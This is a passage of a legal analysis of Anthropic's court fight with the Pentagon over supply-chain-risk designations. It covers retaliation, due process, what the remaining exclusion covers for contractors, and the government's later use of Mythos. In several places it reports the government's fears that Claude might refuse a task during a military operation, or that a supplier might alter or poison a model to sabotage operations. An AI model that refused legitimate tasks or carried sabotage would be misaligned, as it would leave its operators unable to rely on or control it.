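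Courts sometimes accept such a justification. When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations, a test known as *Pickering* balancing. For example, an agency may be able to drop a consultant whose public attacks make working together impossible. Judge Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would win even if it did. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent" to give a yes or no answer.

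Judge Lin also thought the Pentagon had written its security case to fit a decision it had already made. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth's post. The only earlier document was a contractor's background report dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and she found that it did not support the alleged risks. The Pentagon's reasons then changed. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

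The government also relied on a leaked message Amodei wrote to his staff on 27 February. In it he called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. But the press published the message on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, and nothing suggests that he had seen it by then. Even if he had, the message would have been an awkward defense, because it was further criticism of the government.

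The majority's best evidence is the order of events. Amodei had argued for limits on military AI for years, and the Pentagon had responded by giving his company more work. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract term. If Anthropic had accepted the term by the deadline, it would very probably have avoided designation.

Judge Lin disagreed, citing a court filing in which the government said it feared secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as an admission that accepting the term would not have helped. That seems too much to infer from a legal argument written months later. Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation.

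### Where refusal ends and speech begins

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei rejected a contract term and explained publicly why he considered it dangerous. The majority treated the statement as a "final, public refusal to assent", while Judge Lin treated it as criticism of the government on a matter of public concern. Because it was both, the two courts could date the cause of the designation to the same day and still disagree about what that cause was.

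The majority also defined the relevant speech narrowly. It asked whether the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI, and sensibly answered no. Judge Lin asked a different question, whether the Pentagon had punished the company for taking this dispute to the public, so someone could accept the majority's answer and still agree with her.

Comparing Anthropic with a hypothetical company that refused the same term but said nothing in public is better than applying one rule to all refusals. If every refusal were protected speech, the government could never insist on a term, and if a public refusal counted only as a refusal, officials could punish any critic who was negotiating a contract.

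A company that had stayed silent would also have lost its Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic had no grounds to complain about losing its own. It is much harder to believe that Trump would have banned a silent company from every federal agency, or that Hegseth would have announced on X that no military contractor could do business with it. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation is convincing for those measures. She thought announcing the punishment before doing the paperwork made little sense except as a way to make "a public example" of Anthropic.

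The exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain is a closer case. The department wanted the term badly and would probably have stopped using Claude in any event, but it could have done so through ordinary contracting. The record contains no mention of supply chain risk from before the dispute became public, so the Pentagon had little evidence that a private refusal would also have led to a designation.

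The rulings conflict partly because the courts reviewed different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under Section 4713, while Judge Lin reviewed the wider measures as well. But she also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, a very similar exclusion based on the same memorandum. On that point, the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

### What notice the Pentagon owed Anthropic

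The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something a person or company has a right to. Damage to reputation alone does not trigger this requirement. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work, and that the two losses together entitled it to a hearing.

The statutes have their own procedures. Section 4713 requires advance notice and a chance to respond, but according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the secretary may delay both for "an urgent national security interest". He must then provide them as soon as practicable. Section 3252 does not require advance notice to the company and relies on checks inside the government, including a report to Congress.

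| Date | What Anthropic received |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's public post, which ended "This decision is final" |
| 4 March | Formal notice, effective immediately |
| 19 March | The supporting documents, including Michael's memorandum, ten days after it sued |
| 3 June | Hegseth's refusal to reconsider |

The Pentagon said the matter was too urgent for advance notice. It was about to go to war with Iran, and a danger can be urgent even if removing it takes months. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the need for speed justified giving Anthropic its hearing afterwards.

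But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for another six months, and Judge Lin did not consider worries about future versions urgent. Two weeks' notice would have done little damage, since the department later extended its own removal deadline by 27 days with no public sign of harm.

Advance notice might also have let Anthropic correct a serious mistake. Judge Lin found that the company could easily have dispelled Michael's belief that it was able to disable or change an installed copy of Claude.

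### Why only one court called the errors harmless

A court can overlook an agency's procedural mistake if the mistake made no difference. The two courts reached opposite results on this point partly because they considered different mistakes.

In the Washington case, Anthropic alleged that it had not been given advance notice under Section 4713. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had received the documents on 19 March and responded, but had failed to change Hegseth's mind. Since Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", the majority reasoned, it could no longer show that not being heard earlier had harmed it.

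In California, the mistakes were in the Section 3252 procedure:

- Hegseth's statements that no milder measure would do were boilerplate, and his six identical notices to congressional committees lacked the explanation that the law requires.
- Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's own regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

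Michael replied that a reorganization had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but the regulations had not changed. Judge Lin held that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result. She could not say that of steps meant to make the secretary consider alternatives and let Congress check his reasoning.

The courts conflict on the constitutional question. A hearing in February probably would not have changed Hegseth's decision, given how firmly he held to it in June. But by June he had defended the designation in two courts for nearly three months, so his answer then is weak evidence of what he would have done before announcing it. A hearing held after the announcement also gives officials a reason to defend a choice they have already made in public.

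Judge Lin relied here on D.C. Circuit precedents. On 18 August 2026, in a case about the Chinese company Hesai, that court held that the Pentagon should have given notice before labeling Hesai a "Chinese military company". The court said it "cannot presume" that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The next day, Anthropic's lawyers sent the judges in their own case a new ruling to consider, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The ruling was very probably *Hesai*.

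### What Judge Lin's judgment forbids

Judge Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, with the exact terms in a separate order. The injunction was to stop the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's ban, but it does not bind Trump, who was not a party.

Judge Lin also ruled against Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order, but had refused to agree to an injunction against it. She denied the government's request to delay the permanent injunction by seven days, because her preliminary order had been in effect for five months and the government had not identified any harm from it.

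Anthropic failed to prove its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. Four bodies that had taken no part in the measures, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, won on every claim. Five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, defeated one statutory claim because they had not clearly made final decisions, but they lost on free speech and due process.

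The Pentagon may still choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, as it could under her preliminary order. Lawfare published a commentary making the same point, that the government can stop using a supplier without extraordinary powers. The Section 4713 designation also stayed in force.

### The outside briefs

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in Washington, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. ACLU and CDT (2026) focused on gaps in surveillance law. Four technology groups, including TechNet and CCIA, filed another brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026).

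In California, contractors' associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". The associations have an interest in limiting the government's power over its suppliers, but their members' fear is relevant because courts in retaliation cases consider whether a measure would discourage others from speaking. In another brief to the court, 38 employees of AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers.

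Thayer argued in a brief supporting the government that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations without intending sabotage. The majority later adopted a similar view.

### The request for a rehearing and the appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition's four arguments. Anthropic argued that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and excused a claim of urgency that took up "a single conclusory sentence". It also argued that it received less protection than the court's precedents give alleged foreign terrorist organizations, and that the majority ignored Hegseth's own words about the company's ideology.

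The due process argument looks like the strongest basis for a rehearing. Full appeals courts rehear cases partly to keep their decisions consistent, and *Hesai* had been decided only five weeks before the majority ruled. The judges could also decide the due process question without settling what "manipulate" means or why Hegseth acted. But winning on notice alone might not help Anthropic much. In *Hesai* and two earlier cases about alleged terrorist groups, the D.C. Circuit sent the designations back for a proper hearing but left them in force.

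Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the similar rulings the court let stand. The court's membership may also help Anthropic, since Democratic presidents had appointed seven of its eleven active judges as of the start of 2025. But the judges have not simply divided by party so far. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson, who dissented.

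Full-court rehearings are rare, and a majority of the active judges must vote for one. Some judges may hesitate to interfere with a military purchasing decision, as all three panel judges did in April. A rehearing would ordinarily cancel the September judgment, but the designation would remain in force unless the court suspended it. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

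It is unclear whether the government has appealed the final judgment in California. Its Ninth Circuit appeal, which is on hold, concerns the preliminary injunction. The final judgment has largely replaced that injunction, so the government would normally need to file a new appeal. The deadline is 60 days after a final judgment, which would have been 26 October if the period began on 27 August. Bot Mutiny's October account of the litigation mentions no new appeal.

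If the Ninth Circuit reviews the judgment, the government will probably rely on a 2026 decision in which that court found that a few hostile remarks accompanying an executive order did not prove retaliation. Judge Lin distinguished that case because the punishments imposed on Anthropic themselves contained the hostile language.

The full D.C. Circuit does not appear to have acted on the rehearing petition by early December, so the Section 4713 designation remained in force.

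## How far the exclusion reaches

After the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, a defense contractor can still buy Claude but cannot use it in much of its Pentagon work. The government took four measures against Anthropic, each with a different legal basis, though people often speak of them as a single ban.

| Measure | Legal basis | What the courts did | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
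| Ending the Pentagon's own use of Claude and its contracts with Anthropic | The ordinary power to choose suppliers | Left it alone | Yes, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon formally ended the contracts |
| Keeping Claude out of contractors' work on covered military systems | Sections 3252 and 4713 | Judge Lin set aside the first designation; the D.C. Circuit upheld the second | Yes, under Section 4713 |
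| Forbidding contractors any business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful | No |
| Ordering every federal agency to stop using Claude | The president's authority over agencies; Trump's post cited no law | Judge Lin barred the agencies in the case from carrying it out | Not for those agencies |

### Ending the Pentagon's own contracts

The Pentagon can stop buying from Anthropic without finding that the company poses a risk. Judge Lin cited a 1940 Supreme Court decision, *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, to support the Pentagon's broad freedom to choose whom it works with, and Anthropic did not dispute that freedom.

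Accounts differ on whether the department has formally ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled them after the March notice. But the government later argued to Judge Lin that Anthropic did not need an injunction, partly because the company had not yet lost its federal contracts. The government's statement is the better evidence. The $200 million in the July 2025 agreement was only a ceiling, so the department may be able to stop spending without terminating a contract.

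### Keeping Claude out of contractors' military work

The Section 3252 designation, now set aside, applied only to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or inside a weapon, and to information technology bought to go into them. At the March hearing, the government's lawyers conceded that the designation only stopped Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor on such systems, according to *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a guide for contractors by the law firm A&O Shearman. A company with an ordinary license could still have used Claude Code to write software for such a system.

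The Section 4713 designation, which survives, covers the Pentagon's purchases of information technology more generally. A&O Shearman notes that these include products and services in which the technology is only embedded or incidental. The department can tell contractors to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor, and it can decide that a company relying on Anthropic is not a "responsible source" for future contracts. As the D.C. Circuit's opinion explains, the statute says the department "may" take such actions, so the department can enforce the exclusion in some places and not in others.

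Section 4713 applies to contractors mainly through FAR 52.204-30, a standard clause in federal contracts. The clause forbids them to use an excluded supplier's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if they deliver none of those products to the government. They must look for any such use, report it within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten.

It is uncertain whether the clause applies to Claude. In April, the law firm Wiley wrote in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) that the government had issued no exclusion order against Anthropic under the 2018 act. If the clause depends on such an order, the designation alone does not trigger it. In July, the law firm Mayer Brown said only that the designation "may trigger" these duties, in its guide *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026).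 The Pentagon can avoid the problem by writing its own contract term. Davies's first removal memo told officials to put the restriction into all current and future contracts, and companies that sign those contracts must obey it.

### Forbidding any business with Anthropic

Hegseth's February ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced Amazon's cloud business, which worked with both Anthropic and the Pentagon, to choose between them.

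Congress expressly authorized a similarly wide ban in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, the so-called Huawei ban, which prohibited contractors from using certain telecommunications equipment even outside their federal work. But Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) found no comparable basis in procurement law for Hegseth's ban. Mayer Brown (2026) also pointed out in March that the Pentagon did not claim that its formal notice to Anthropic covered commercial contracts.

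A government lawyer told Judge Lin that month that the ban was no longer part of the case, according to Lawfare. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and Judge Lin thought it still mattered because the department could enforce it by quietly declining to hire companies that ignored it.

The judge's ruling ended the ban's legal force, but some companies may act as if it still applies. In October, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. That could make sense for a company that can't easily separate its military work from the rest, but the law doesn't require it.

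### The president's order to all agencies

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order within days. Judge Lin's August order quotes instructions at the State Department to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which had agreed in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government, moved to remove Anthropic from its list of approved vendors.

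On 3 April, the day after Judge Lin's preliminary injunction took effect, the General Services Administration announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products, Wiley reports. Other agencies in the case may use Claude again, but none has to. The injunction does not cover decisions that the Federal Housing Finance Agency makes as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

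Other agencies might still be able to exclude Anthropic under Section 4713, which gives its power to the head of each agency. According to Mayer Brown, only the Pentagon had used it against Anthropic as of July. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of the law would make it easier for a Treasury secretary, for example, to justify a designation. Anthropic could argue that such a designation was the president's unlawful order in another form, and Judge Lin meant her injunction to guard against further retaliation.

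### A contractor with three uses for Claude

Suppose a company writes guidance software for a missile under a Pentagon contract, runs its own payroll and builds a booking system for a chain of hospitals. Its programmers use Claude for all three.

| Use of Claude | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Running inside the missile's software | Forbidden |
| Helping to write the missile's code, without being part of the finished product | Probably forbidden |
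| Writing or running the company's payroll software | Probably allowed |
| Writing the hospitals' booking system | Allowed |

The missile code is the difficult case. The finished program contains no part of Claude, so it does not raise the D.C. Circuit majority's main concern, that Claude could refuse a task during an attack. But the standard clause also covers products that a contractor uses without delivering them. Applying it to Claude Code seems fairly natural, because the Pentagon is paying for the code to be written, though A&O Shearman calls that interpretation aggressive. If the contract contains neither the clause nor a similar term, the company has a better argument that it may use Claude.

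It is also unclear whether the company should replace missile code that Claude wrote before March. Replacing it could be expensive and introduce new errors, and leaving it in place would not give Anthropic any access to the missile.

Payroll falls between military and commercial work. Mayer Brown advises contractors to sort their uses of Claude into direct performance of a contract, business systems that support federal work, and purely commercial activity. A company's ordinary payroll program pays its missile engineers but does not help build the missile. A timekeeping system that the company set up to meet the terms of its missile contract would be harder to separate from the military work.

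The exclusion does not cover the hospital work. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* confirmed in April that companies could do business with both Anthropic and the military, and the September ruling did not revive Hegseth's wider ban. The same would apply to work for a civilian federal agency, unless the agency's contract excluded Claude.

### Forms that demand more than the law

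The forms a contractor has to sign may make it give up more than the law requires. Mayer Brown found that different Pentagon offices were sending contractors different certificates, and that some main contractors were writing their own for subcontractors. On one type of form, a subcontractor could either certify, after a full audit of its systems and suppliers, that it had no Anthropic products, or submit a plan to remove them all by a fixed date.

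The missile company could not truthfully choose the first option if it used Claude for payroll. The second would commit it to removing Claude from work where no law forbids its use. Another form had checkboxes so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either one. Many of the longer questionnaires cite the federal law against false statements, so a careless answer could have serious consequences.

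Mayer Brown recommends answering only for the contracts and clauses that apply, and recording any extra costs, which the contractor may be able to recover. A large company with its own lawyers can do that, but a small supplier that depends on one main contractor may find it easier to stop using Claude altogether, which is what Hegseth's unlawful ban would have forced it to do.

### Mythos and the claim of risk

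While contractors were removing Claude, parts of the government were adopting Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. Judge Lin cited news reports from about that time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, and that the White House budget office was setting up procedures for other agencies to use it. Anthropic described Amodei's talks at the White House on 17 April as "productive and constructive".

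NASA's use complied with the orders then in force, because the preliminary injunction had blocked the president's ban. The National Security Agency's use was harder to reconcile with them, since the agency belongs to the Pentagon and the Section 4713 designation was still in effect. The department may have exempted the agency or chosen not to enforce the exclusion there.

Judge Lin considered this cooperation inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. Michael treated Mythos as a separate matter and saw no contradiction. In September he wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on the company, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

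The best defense of Michael's position is that the Pentagon's mission and systems differ from those of other users. If Mythos refuses to examine software, a civilian agency can try another model the next day, but a commander may not have time to do so during an operation. Cybersecurity staff can also check a flaw Mythos reports before acting on it.

This defense works if the risk is that Claude will refuse a task, as the D.C. Circuit majority understood it, but it is much weaker if the risk is sabotage. A company willing to poison a model would have an excellent opportunity in one that searches government software for weaknesses, and the National Security Agency handles some of the country's most sensitive information. If the reports about the agency are right, the Pentagon either did not take the danger of sabotage very seriously or believed it could control the danger.

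The second possibility creates a different problem for the Pentagon, which had to find that no milder measure would be enough. If the department could judge one Anthropic model safe enough for one agency, it could presumably have judged other uses separately. The use of Mythos also suggests that Hegseth's clean break was incomplete.

### What it cost Anthropic

The Pentagon's direct business was much smaller than the losses Anthropic feared. If the department had spent the agreement's full $200 million evenly over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year. Anthropic told Judge Lin that, with all the measures in force, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that yearly amount.

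Most of the feared loss would therefore have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

These figures came from Anthropic, which had a reason to overestimate its losses because it was seeking an injunction. The government did not rebut them, but replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Judge Lin thought the increase reflected her preliminary injunction, which had restored the earlier situation. That is probably part of the explanation, but investors could also have valued Anthropic more highly because its commercial business was growing.

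The D.C. Circuit was describing only the Section 4713 designation when it called the financial risk "relatively contained", so its assessment conflicts less with Anthropic's estimate of billions than it seems to. That estimate assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. Since the injunction took effect on 2 April, Anthropic has been able to do most of that business. Under the remaining exclusion, it loses the Pentagon's own orders, contractors' military work and any customers who stay away out of caution.

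### Whether other suppliers should worry

Trade associations told Judge Lin that the measures had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and left their members in "a compliance crisis". They said some companies would have to redesign their government products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Clearer rules would solve much of that problem but would not remove the associations' fear that the Pentagon could treat the next supplier the same way.

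That fear grew after the D.C. Circuit's decision. CCIA warned that the 2018 law could become "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had argued much the same in its California lawsuit, saying the principles at stake affected every contractor whose views the government dislikes. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that companies might become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

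The law sets limits, including written findings and review by the D.C. Circuit. It also covers only information technology, so a company that sells boots faces little risk from it. Under the D.C. Circuit majority's view of why the Pentagon acted, a supplier may criticize the department as long as it accepts the department's terms.

These limits do little to reassure a software company negotiating with the Pentagon. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's decision, with the exclusion in force throughout, and then lost. A company that earns a third of its income from military work might accept a term it dislikes rather than risk the same outcome. The Pentagon would then get what it wanted without designating anyone, so the associations could be right even if there is never a second case.

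### Action in Congress

Congress could amend either supply chain law. It could limit Section 4713 to deceptive acts, as Judge Henderson would, or authorize a complete ban on business with Anthropic, as it did for the equipment covered by the Huawei ban. It does not appear to have done either by early December.

Judge Lin noted that congressional committees did not ask for more information after receiving Hegseth's incomplete notices about the Section 3252 designation. She would not infer from this that a proper explanation would have made no difference.

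Any change is most likely to come through the annual defense bill. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but a committee vote doesn't change the law. The department doesn't have to answer the questions that Senators Warren and Gallego sent it.
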